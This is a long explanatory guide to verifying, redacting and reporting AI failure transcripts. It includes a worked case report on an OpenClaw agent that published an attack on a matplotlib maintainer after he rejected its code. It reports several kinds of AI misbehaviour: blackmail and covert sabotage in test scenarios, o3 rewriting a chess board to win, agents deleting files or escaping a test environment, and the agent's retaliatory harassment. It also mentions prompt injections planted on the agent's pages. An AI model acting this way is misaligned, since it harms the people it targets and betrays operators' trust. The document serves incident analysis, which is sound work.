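For the last row, the researchers counted a narrower behaviour than coaching, because they had no reliable automated way to score coaching. The narrower behaviour does not occur in the transcript's main episode. Someone who saw only the transcript and the zero might wrongly conclude that the coaching was a one-off. The researchers had also revised the scenario, and Claude Opus 4.5 had disclosed information more often in earlier versions.

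Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but not which model is worst. Gemini showed the behaviour in 11 of 20 runs, which by their method gives a 95% interval of 34% to 74%. They also developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might fail just as often in a scenario developed against them.

Ten of the other models showed no covert sabotage in 200 runs, 20 per model. By the rule of three, their average rate is probably below 1.5%. For any one model, however, zero in 20 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 14%.

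A result of zero also applies only to the conditions tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0% in the original blackmail scenario. Lynch and colleagues report that the rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that it was in a test.

### "Lessons from a Chimp" and the reply

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue against relying on striking examples in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers had noted down the most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Enthusiasm for the research collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded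 every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in AI research. They acknowledge that most of the papers report percentages and that many share their code and transcripts to a high standard. But they object that the discussion dwells on "cherry-picked examples", which journalists and other researchers repeat without the caveats. One of their cases is GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker, where the short version omitted the human help GPT-4 received. The evaluators published most of that transcript, though not the initial prompt, so Summerfield and colleagues overstate when they write that it is not public.

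A percentage can be as misleading as an anecdote if what it counts is defined too loosely. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is clearly cheating. But the study's definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a bad move would fit the definition too. An author who reports "22 failures in 50" therefore needs to define a failure before counting.

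They accept the use of examples to illustrate a behaviour, but recommend that authors also report how often it occurred and in what circumstances. They use a tennis analogy to answer the objection that one example is enough when the worst case is catastrophic. A player who calls a good serve out once could have made a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls suggests cheating.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the blackmail study, welcomed the paper and agreed with much of it. He accepts that claims about how likely a model is to misbehave need control conditions and repeatable measurements, but he argues that a single example can be enough for two other purposes. It can show that a model is capable of something, if the performance is so sophisticated that chance could not have produced it. When researchers stress-test a model's safety training, a single failure also refutes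 the claim that the model always follows its rules. He places the blackmail study in this second group.

That is a good defence of publishing a single transcript, because a developer who has trained a model never to blackmail anyone learns something important from the first case, however contrived. It defends the way people used the study less well. Lynch's announcement presented the study as a warning about behaviour that might appear in real use. A reader who wants to know how soon or how often that might happen needs the evidence that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

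Hubinger's argument about candour is stronger. *Lessons from a Chimp* says the blackmail researchers admitted in supplementary material that their scenario closed off other options. Hubinger answers that they prominently disclosed the artificial set-up from the start. The news coverage supports him, since both Quartz and Fortune included Anthropic's caveat.

The two sides agree more than the titles and headlines suggest. An author who claims only that a failure can happen needs just one genuine transcript, and should label it "existence proof" or "this happened at least once". The author should still report the number of attempts, because many readers will take a vivid example as a sign that the failure is common, even if the author doesn't say so.

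## Checking, redacting and submitting an AI failure transcript

Before publishing a failure report, the author should check that the transcript is genuine, remove text that could harm someone, and decide where to send the report. The transcript needs checking because even a report that gives the prompts, version, settings, attempts and selection process in full can be based on a forged screenshot.

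### Sorting 3.4 million posts

Most public transcripts are images that strangers posted. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, tried to judge such material in bulk for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. They were looking for scheming, or the covert pursuit of unintended goals, but they also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction. They worked in four steps:

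1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from X, dated 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep anything borderline, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
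4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts.

The study's abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but fewer than one in 200 of them scored 5 or more. A post scored 2 if it made a claim without evidence, and 4 if the behaviour was unusual but the evidence was incomplete. The incidents scored as follows:

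| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but only partial, of minor behaviour or with some doubt about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that was limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

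Almost three-quarters of the incidents had the lowest qualifying score, and a threshold of 6 would have left 182. Only one incident scored 8. In it, an agent publicly shamed a maintainer of the software library matplotlib. The scoring model did not always follow its instructions, which were to give a 0 to any post without a transcript. One of the published examples is based on an email exchange rather than a transcript.

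To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77. The consensus was usually the average of two scores, which is less erratic than either score alone, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person. The researchers had also chosen it as the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, so its score is probably a little high. Agreement shows only that raters read a post in the same way, not that the post is genuine.

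### What the rise in incidents can show

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, far more than chance would explain. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI increased 1.3-fold. This is good evidence that people on X were posting more well-documented failures, not just complaining more.

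The 4.9-fold rise in reported incidents is weak evidence that models had become more likely to fail, because nobody knows how many runs these users did. If their use of agents also grew 4.9-fold, the failure rate stayed the same. That is quite possible, since OpenClaw, an agent framework that features in several of the incidents, only came out in November 2025. Users may also have become more willing to post screenshots of failures. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations.

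Later counts have the same weakness. The Loss of Control Observatory, which continues this work, recorded more than 300 reported incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news stories and covers every kind of AI harm, added 148 incidents from May to July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The totals differ mostly because the two projects use different sources and count different kinds of incidents.

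### Four ways a report can mislead

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways in which a post could mislead them. They relied mainly on instructions to the scoring model to deal with these, but the author of a single report can investigate further:

| Problem | What the study did | What an author can do |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript is fake | Rejected scams, jokes and promotions, and judged plausibility | Ask for the original conversation and compare it with the image |
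| The transcript is real but the user's account of it is false or exaggerated | Marked down posts with unclear context | Ask for the earlier messages and the settings |
| An ordinary error looks like scheming | Told the model to assume an error when in doubt | Rerun the task with clearer instructions |
| The failure happened in a test, not in real use | Excluded posts that the model recognised as experiments | Ask who set up the run and why |

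The researchers did not routinely contact the people who posted, though they suggest doing so when more certainty is needed. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report suspected reactions to medicines. Some of those reports are wrong, but a pattern across hundreds can still be useful. Someone reporting a single failure can't rely on such a pattern.

Ordinary errors are the hardest of the four to exclude. In one incident, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. A misunderstood instruction explains this at least as well as a hidden goal. The researchers concede that the same is true of most of the serious harms they found.

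Several of their other examples rely on a confession. One agent recommended a design that would have kept it in charge of other software, then "admitted" to a bias towards control when the user confronted it. Since chatbots tend to agree with their users, they may confess to whatever a user accuses them of. An author should include the confession in the transcript but not treat it as evidence of motive.

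### Screenshots, links, logs and provider records

A reader who opens a public share link on the chatbot company's own site sees text that the company has stored. The user cannot retype the replies, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues' claim that these links "cannot be doctored or faked" is true in a narrow sense, but the user can still stage the conversation.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, people who open a share link do not see the user's custom instructions. Someone could therefore write "If I ask about salt, recommend bromide" there, ask about salt in a new chat and share a genuine link to dangerous advice. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a user can also share one reply without the request that produced it. A link from a personal account includes only the conversation up to when the user created or last updated the link,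 so it may omit a correction in the chatbot's next message.

This table ranks the main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What may be missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Someone has an image of such an exchange | Anything outside the frame; anyone can alter the words |
| Share link | The company has stored this text as part of a conversation | Custom instructions, later messages, sometimes everything except one reply |
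| Exported log or raw API response | The fullest record that a user can normally obtain | The hidden system prompt; the user could have edited the file |
| Record confirmed by the provider | The exchange took place, on an identified version with a known input | Anything the provider prefers not to disclose |

An exported log ranks above a share link because it is more complete, but it is easier to falsify, so a checker should ask for both. ChatGPT's export for personal accounts lists the ID of each share link and of the conversation it came from, so the checker can match the two. The export also includes the custom instructions. If the stakes are high, the checker can watch the user download the file during a video call.

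A share link stops working if the user deletes the link, the conversation or the account. Outsiders cannot open links from a company's or university's ChatGPT workspace. The checker should save a dated copy and write in the report what they saw, for example, "On 4 May 2026 I opened the link and compared all 22 messages with the transcript below."

Providers have the best records but also a reason to make an incident look minor, so an outside investigation is even stronger evidence than their own account. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes how agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently, so the public does not have to rely on OpenAI's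 account alone.

### Who has to agree to publication

Under CARE, the patient or a relative reads the case report and approves it. An AI log can involve several people with different claims to be consulted:

- **The user** is in much the same position as a patient, and should read the redacted transcript before agreeing to publication. A user who was unwell during the conversation should be asked again after recovering.
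- **Bystanders** are people whose names appear in emails, files or web pages that the model read or acted on. They never chose to use the AI, so the author should remove their details unless they agree to be named.
- **The operator** is the person or company that ran the agent. It should have a chance to correct errors and protect its passwords, but not to veto the report, because it may be responsible for the failure.

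Shaffer Shane and colleagues treated the posts they studied as consensually shared, because the users had published them to raise concern. But a user who posts a screenshot cannot consent on behalf of the other people in it. The researchers removed usernames before analysing the posts, but their paper gives the ID number of each example post with a link to it, so readers can find the poster in one click. Such links are worth including because they let others check the evidence, but an author who includes them should not promise anonymity.

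Clinical authors remove names, places and, in the United States, exact dates. An AI failure report has to keep the date of the run, since it helps to identify the model version, but its author can remove birthdays and appointments mentioned in the conversation. Names also appear in file paths, email signatures and tool output, which clinical authors seldom have to check. The author should give each person a consistent label, such as "[Person 2]", so that readers can still tell who instructed the agent and who was harmed.

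Redacting the transcript achieves little if the original share link still works. Once the checker has compared the transcript with the linked original, the user should delete the link. Deletion doesn't affect copies that other people have already continued in their own accounts, so a user who has posted the link widely cannot fully withdraw the conversation.

### Withholding dangerous or proprietary text

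Some text, such as working instructions for an attack, should stay out of the report even if everyone consents. The author should explain the omission where it occurs. A note might read: "[38 words removed from the agent's reply: a working attack on a mail server flaw that has no fix yet. The server's developers have the full text and will consider requests from security researchers. The author will review this omission on 1 March 2027.]"

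Readers can then see that the model complied, how much is missing and whom to ask. A solid black bar hides all of this, and could cover either a harmless name or the instruction that caused the failure.

How much to redact depends on the kind of text. Readers don't need to see a password, so the author can replace it with a label, and the owner should change the password. If the transcript contains dangerous instructions, the author can usually remove only the steps and keep the user's request and the opening of the reply.

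A confidential system prompt is harder to redact, because it may contain the cause of the failure. If the operator will not publish it, an independent person can read it and report what they found, for example: "Dr A. Khan read the whole prompt, 1,900 words, and found no instruction to delete files or to avoid asking for permission." Readers of the TaskRabbit log have no such assurance about the initial prompt that ARC Evals withheld.

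Before publication, the author can give the redacted version to someone who has not seen the original and ask what they think happened. If the original shows that their answer is wrong, the author has removed too much or labelled the redactions badly.

### What incident forms ask for

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and people review them before adding them. It mostly collects already published accounts. Its entry for the bromide poisoning groups five reports and reprints *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* without the table of test results. The page has no separate field for the prompt or the model version, so readers learn only what the doctors wrote.

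The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has designed a form that governments and databases could share. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) took 88 possible questions from four existing sources and cut them to 29. Only seven are compulsory: the title, a description, how the AI was involved, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date of the incident and the name and version of the system are optional.

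European rules put the duty to report on companies. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises. Companies that sign the code must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

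The OECD form and the European code cover few of the five disclosures:

| Disclosure | OECD framework | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and system context | No separate question, but could go in supporting material | Not named; chain of events |
| Model version | Optional | The model's involvement |
| Sampling settings | No separate question | Not named |
| Number of attempts | No separate question; optional steps to reproduce the incident | Not named |
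| Selection process | No separate question | Not named |

The gaps matter less under the European code, because the company already has the logs and must analyse the root cause. It must also provide a way for users and other outsiders to report incidents. A user's report should include the date, time and conversation ID so that the company can find its own record.

Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for reporting serious incidents. The EU has since postponed its wider obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

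*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a flaw report that is better suited to transcripts. It is for outsiders who find a fault in an AI system, whether or not the fault has harmed anyone. The report includes the system version, a session ID, the time of the flaw and an estimate of how common it is. For some flaws it also calls for example inputs and outputs, files for repeating the test, and a statistical argument that the flaw is real. An author who has separated the search from the test, and counted both, already has most of this information.

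### What journals can demand

An incident database is less able than a journal to require a completed checklist, because people who report to it usually gain nothing and may give up if the form is long. Anonymous reporting, one of the design choices discussed in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), protects people who report on their employers but can make it impossible to ask them for missing details.

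Research papers can be much more informative. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) followed the CHART checklist in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, which tested how 17 chatbots respond to a user who mentions suicidal thoughts and then declines outside help. They report using no system prompt, a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 5,000 tokens per reply, and running each of 15 opening messages ten times per chatbot. A supplement lists the chatbot versions.

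Even so, they quote one exchange, in which Claude Opus 5 stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, and they don't explain how they chose it, which CHART doesn't require. Their averages show that the exchange was typical of the Claude models, which almost always stopped that early. If a database entry included the same exchange without the averages, readers couldn't tell whether it was typical.

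Authors can fit the missing disclosures into existing forms. On a form that follows the OECD framework, the full transcript and prompts can go under supporting material, and the settings and number of attempts under steps to reproduce. The selection process belongs in the first lines of the description, which is compulsory and will be read by more people. If the author sends the report to several places, each copy should include the reference numbers of the others so that nobody counts the same failure more than once.

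## A completed case report of one AI failure

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. This was the only incident to score 8 in *Scheming in the wild*, and it makes a good worked example because so much of the evidence is public. That evidence includes the discussion of the change on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agent's blog posts, Shambaugh's accounts and a statement from the anonymous person who ran the agent.

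### A short form for AI failures

The form below combines CARE with items from the checklists for AI studies. It is an illustration, not an adopted standard.

| Field | What the author enters | CARE item |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Title and summary | The failure in plain words, with the model's name | 1 (title) and 3 (abstract) |
| 2. Model and version | Model identifier, provider and means of access | 5 (patient information) |
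| 3. System context | System prompt, memory, files, tools and permissions | 5 |
| 4. Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, output limit | None; from GUIDE-LLM |
| 5. Timeline | Dated events before and after the failure | 7 (timeline) |
| 6. What was observed | The model's output and actions | 6 (examination) |
| 7. Human involvement | Instructions, hints, approvals and corrections | 9 (treatment), loosely |
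| 8. Attempts and selection | Runs that could have failed, and why this one became the example | None; from GUIDE-LLM |
| 9. Reruns | Results of repeating the run, with any changes | 10 (follow-up), which can include rechallenge |
| 10. Alternative explanations | Evidence for and against each | 8 (diagnostic assessment) |
| 11. Perspectives | The operator's account and the affected person's | 12 (patient's perspective) |
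| 12. Consent and redactions | Who agreed to publication, and what is missing | 13 (consent) |
| 13. What the case supports | Conclusions that one case can bear | 11 (discussion) |

Each entry also needs a label for the strength of its source. "Documented" means a public record from the time shows it. "Stated" means the only source is the operator, Shambaugh or the agent's own output. "Unknown" covers the rest.

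### Fields 1 to 4: summary and set-up

**Title:** OpenClaw agent, model unknown, publishes an attack on a matplotlib maintainer who rejected its code: a case report.

**Summary.** An agent that could post on the web without approval published a post attacking a volunteer who had closed its code contribution (documented). The agent's operator denies ordering the attack (stated). The system prompt that the operator later released encourages confrontation but does not mention retaliation (stated). The agent's underlying model is unknown, as are the operator's messages before the attack.

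Most of what is known about the set-up comes from the operator. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* quotes the operator's statement and reprints SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file serves as a system prompt, and the agent can edit it.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Several models from several providers, used in turn | Stated by the operator |
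| | Which of them wrote the post | Unknown |
| System context | OpenClaw, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts | Stated by the operator |
| | Full text of SOUL.md | Stated by the operator |
| | Whether that text was in use on 11 February | Unknown |
| | Memory, and web pages the agent had read | Unknown |
| | GitHub's command-line tool and a blog | Documented |
| | Permission to publish without review | Stated by the operator |
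| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, output limit | Unknown |

The operator switched between providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reported. The date is little help in identifying the model because even the company is unknown. In the case of the GPT-4o version that flattered a user, the date was enough to narrow down which version it was. The AI Incident Database's entry *MJ Rathbun* also records the model as unidentified, and it lists the agent as the deployer, although that was the operator's role.

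The same SOUL.md, without its last few lines, later appeared on the agent's blog. Shambaugh counts this match as evidence that the file is genuine. The evidence is weak because the operator could also publish on that blog, so both copies may come from one person.

### Fields 5 and 6: timeline and observations

The activity record comes from Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout*, which builds on a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him. The details of the code come from two of the agent's own posts, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) and *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026).

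| When | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 February | The operator sets up the agent and connects it to Moltbook | Stated by the operator |
| Tuesday 10 February, evening | A 59-hour stretch of GitHub activity begins | Documented |
| Within the next 8 hours | The agent submits its code change | Documented |
| | The first version replaces 52 uses of one function across 20 files, and the automated build fails | Stated by the agent |
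| | The agent cuts the change to three places and measures a 36% speed gain | Stated by the agent |
| | Shambaugh closes the request | Documented |
| Wednesday 11 February, 8 hours into the stretch | The agent publishes its attack and links to it from the closed request | Documented |
| By Friday 13 February | The agent publishes an apology | Documented |
| After criticism of the attack | The operator tells the agent "you should act more professional" | Stated by the operator |
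| About 17 February | The operator comes forward | Documented |
| By 21 February | The agent's profile announces that it will stop all activity | Documented |

The title *Two Hours of War* refers to the agent's claim that only two hours passed between submitting the code and the public dispute. GitHub records when the request was opened and closed. The timeline would be better if it included these times, because they would show how long the operator had to step in.

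The attack accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping, meaning that he was keeping others out to protect his own position. According to *Two Hours of War*, the attack contrasted his 25% speed improvement, which the project had accepted, with the agent's 36% improvement, and blamed the rejection on "ego and insecurity". The same post lists commands for looking up his profile and past contributions under the label "Research the target". It calls the attack a "Counterattack" and includes "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. The posts are documented, but the only account of the research behind them is the agent's output.

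The agent had some basis for one complaint, since Shambaugh's closing comment said the issue was "intended for human contributors" and gave no technical objection. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh explains that he wrote up the task to give beginners an easy first contribution, and spent longer on the write-up than the fix would have taken. The project also requires a human to be involved in new code. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile. None of this supports the agent's claims about Shambaugh's motives, and he reports that its posts also contained obvious factual errors (stated).

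### Fields 7 to 9: people, attempts and reruns

**Human involvement.** The operator says they gave the agent a broad task, to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and told it to blog frequently about its work. Most later messages were a few words long. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it went up. This account comes only from the operator, and the messages themselves are unknown.

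Shambaugh reprints the operator's denial with the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The sentence comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". An author should quote it as printed and note the likely omission instead of silently correcting it.

The agent also commented on GitHub that its operator's guidance about arguing with maintainers came after the incident. This agrees with the operator's account, but Shambaugh sensibly gives little weight to the comment, in which the agent also claimed to have deployed itself.

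**Attempts and selection.** For this failure, an attempt is any occasion when somebody rejected the agent's code, and the number of attempts is unknown. Shambaugh reports no other attacks. He has released the agent's GitHub activity data, which someone could use to count the rejections that didn't lead to retaliation. The case became known because its target wrote about it, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

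**Reruns.** No reruns are known. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the operator was deleting the agent's virtual machine and server, so an exact rerun would require a surviving copy. Researchers could give the published SOUL.md to new agents running on several models, have a fictional maintainer reject their code on a private copy of the site, and count the attacks. They could then repeat the test without the line "Don't stand down".

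Such a test would show whether the line makes attacks more likely in those models, but not what happened on 11 February. It should also use old copies of the agent's pages. Readers of Shambaugh's blog pointed out that people had since filled the pages with prompt injections (hidden commands for any AI that reads them) and with a string that makes Claude models refuse to continue.

### Field 10: alternative explanations

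Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The evidence about the last possibility is much better than the evidence about the other two.

It is very unlikely that a person was working alone, without AI. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It also produced two researched posts of about 1,000 words each, faster than Shambaugh thinks anyone could have written them by hand. The posts have the headings, bold type and dashes typical of AI writing, while the operator's statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. An early study from Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, but that is a different site, where posing as a bot is easier.

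None of this evidence shows whether a person asked for the attack. Someone could have made the request in ten seconds of the 59-hour stretch, and the model could still have written the post in AI style. The activity record is good evidence that nobody was typing the agent's output, but Shambaugh makes the broader claim that it is good evidence the agent was acting autonomously.

Shambaugh's other arguments that the operator did not order the post are weaker still. He thinks a troll would not have had the agent apologise or would have attacked again, but a troll alarmed by the reaction might have had the agent apologise and stop. The operator had little reason to expect the post to become famous, but people also write spiteful things without hoping for fame. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, which would be a motive, but not until an hour or two after the story began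 to spread. That timing supports Shambaugh's view that opportunists created it.

On the other side, the operator remained anonymous, published no logs and waited six days to come forward, though a careless person afraid of an angry crowd would also behave this way. Without the operator's word, there would be little reason to choose a 75 to 20 split over a more even one.

Another possibility is that the operator told the agent to respond without knowing how it would do so. This would be the case if the agent reported the rejection and the operator sent the usual "you respond, dont ask me". The operator's statement does not rule this out.

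If the published system prompt is genuine, it contains no instruction to retaliate or investigate anyone, and nothing like a jailbreak (wording designed to defeat a model's safety training). It does include "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and an instruction to "Call things out", which would have encouraged an agent that took the rejection for bullying. But it also includes "Charm over cruelty" and "Don't be an asshole", so the prompt cannot fully explain the attack. A separate instruction to blog about its work helps to explain why the agent responded with a blog post. A day earlier, it had blogged in a neutral tone about its own failed build.

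Either the operator or the agent could have written the combative lines. "Your a scientific programming God!" sounds like a hurried human wrote it, while other lines read like AI text. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech entered the file, and mentions the agent's time on Moltbook. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of human and AI edits. Someone else could also have planted an instruction in a page the agent read, which Shambaugh doesn't list as a possibility. Only a record of what the agent had read could rule that out.

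### Fields 11 to 13: perspectives, consent and conclusions

**The operator's perspective.** The operator calls the project a "social experiment" and claims not to know why the agent attacked Shambaugh. The operator also apologized, though Shambaugh considers the apology half-hearted. In the statement, the operator does not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

**The affected person's perspective.** Shambaugh says he was unusually well prepared. He knew that the author was an AI agent and not an obsessive stranger who might hurt him, and he could spend hours that same day drafting a reply. He worries that the next thousand people will not be ready. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

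An author quoting him should use his own posts, because the technology site Ars Technica printed quotations he never wrote and later admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them.

**Consent and redactions.** Shambaugh has told the story under his own name (documented), so there is little point in hiding his name. He may still object to someone else's version, so an author should send him the draft. The operator chose anonymity. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt, and other authors should withhold them too. An author should link to an archived copy of the attack instead of reprinting all of its accusations.

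**What the case supports.** An agent with its own accounts and permission to publish can damage a stranger's reputation before its operator reads what it wrote. People who run such agents should therefore require their own approval before the agent posts about a named person. The case does not show that a particular model is dangerous, because the model is unknown. It also does not show that agents often do this. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that wrote angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors banned it. This second case makes it less likely that the first was a freak event, but it doesn't show how often agents respond this way.

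Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little, since targeted harassment is now easy either way. He is right about the harm to the target, but the remedy depends on the cause. Requiring an operator's approval would stop an agent that attacks people unprompted, but not an operator who wants the attack.

### How the published system prompt changed the reading

In *12th February 2026*, Willison (2026) described the agent as autonomous enough to answer the rejection with a link to its attack. A week later, the security writer Bruce Schneier passed on the story in *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), and a reader objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

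Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had considered two possibilities. Either a person had told the agent to attack, perhaps through a line in SOUL.md about retaliating against anyone who crossed it, or the behaviour had grown out of something close to OpenClaw's harmless default file. The published text fits neither version well:

| Default lines that Shambaugh quoted | Published file |
|---|---|
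| "You're becoming someone" | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| "have opinions" | "Have strong opinions" |
| "be resourceful before asking" | "Be resourceful", with much the same meaning |
| "be genuinely helpful" | No such line |
| None on standing firm | "Don't stand down" |

If the file is genuine, it contained no rule about retaliation. Shambaugh finds it remarkable how ordinary the document is, and it is mild compared with a jailbreak. But somebody or something had made it noticeably more aggressive than the default, so a headline such as "helpful coding assistant turns on maintainer" would be wrong.

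Longterm Wiki had noticed that the agent's 26 copied code projects were mostly in computational chemistry and scientific Python, but could not tell whether someone had chosen that specialty or the model had drifted into it. In their statement, the operator said they had limited the agent to scientific software but told it to find projects itself, so the leaning towards chemistry may have come from the model.

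### The field that limits the conclusions most

The gap in the human involvement field limits the conclusions most, because the messages between the operator and the agent before the attack are missing. The reader who asked for the prompt was right to want it, but the prompt does not show whether the agent acted alone. Knowing the model would allow better reruns, but even if the model attacked the maintainer in 50 out of 50 reruns, that would not show whether this operator had sent an instruction.

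A complete log of those first eight hours would contain any such message. It might also identify the model, the version of SOUL.md in use and the pages the agent had read. The operator has not published such a log, and may have deleted the only full copy when deleting the virtual machine. The model providers may have kept parts of it, but they would need to know which account to look for.
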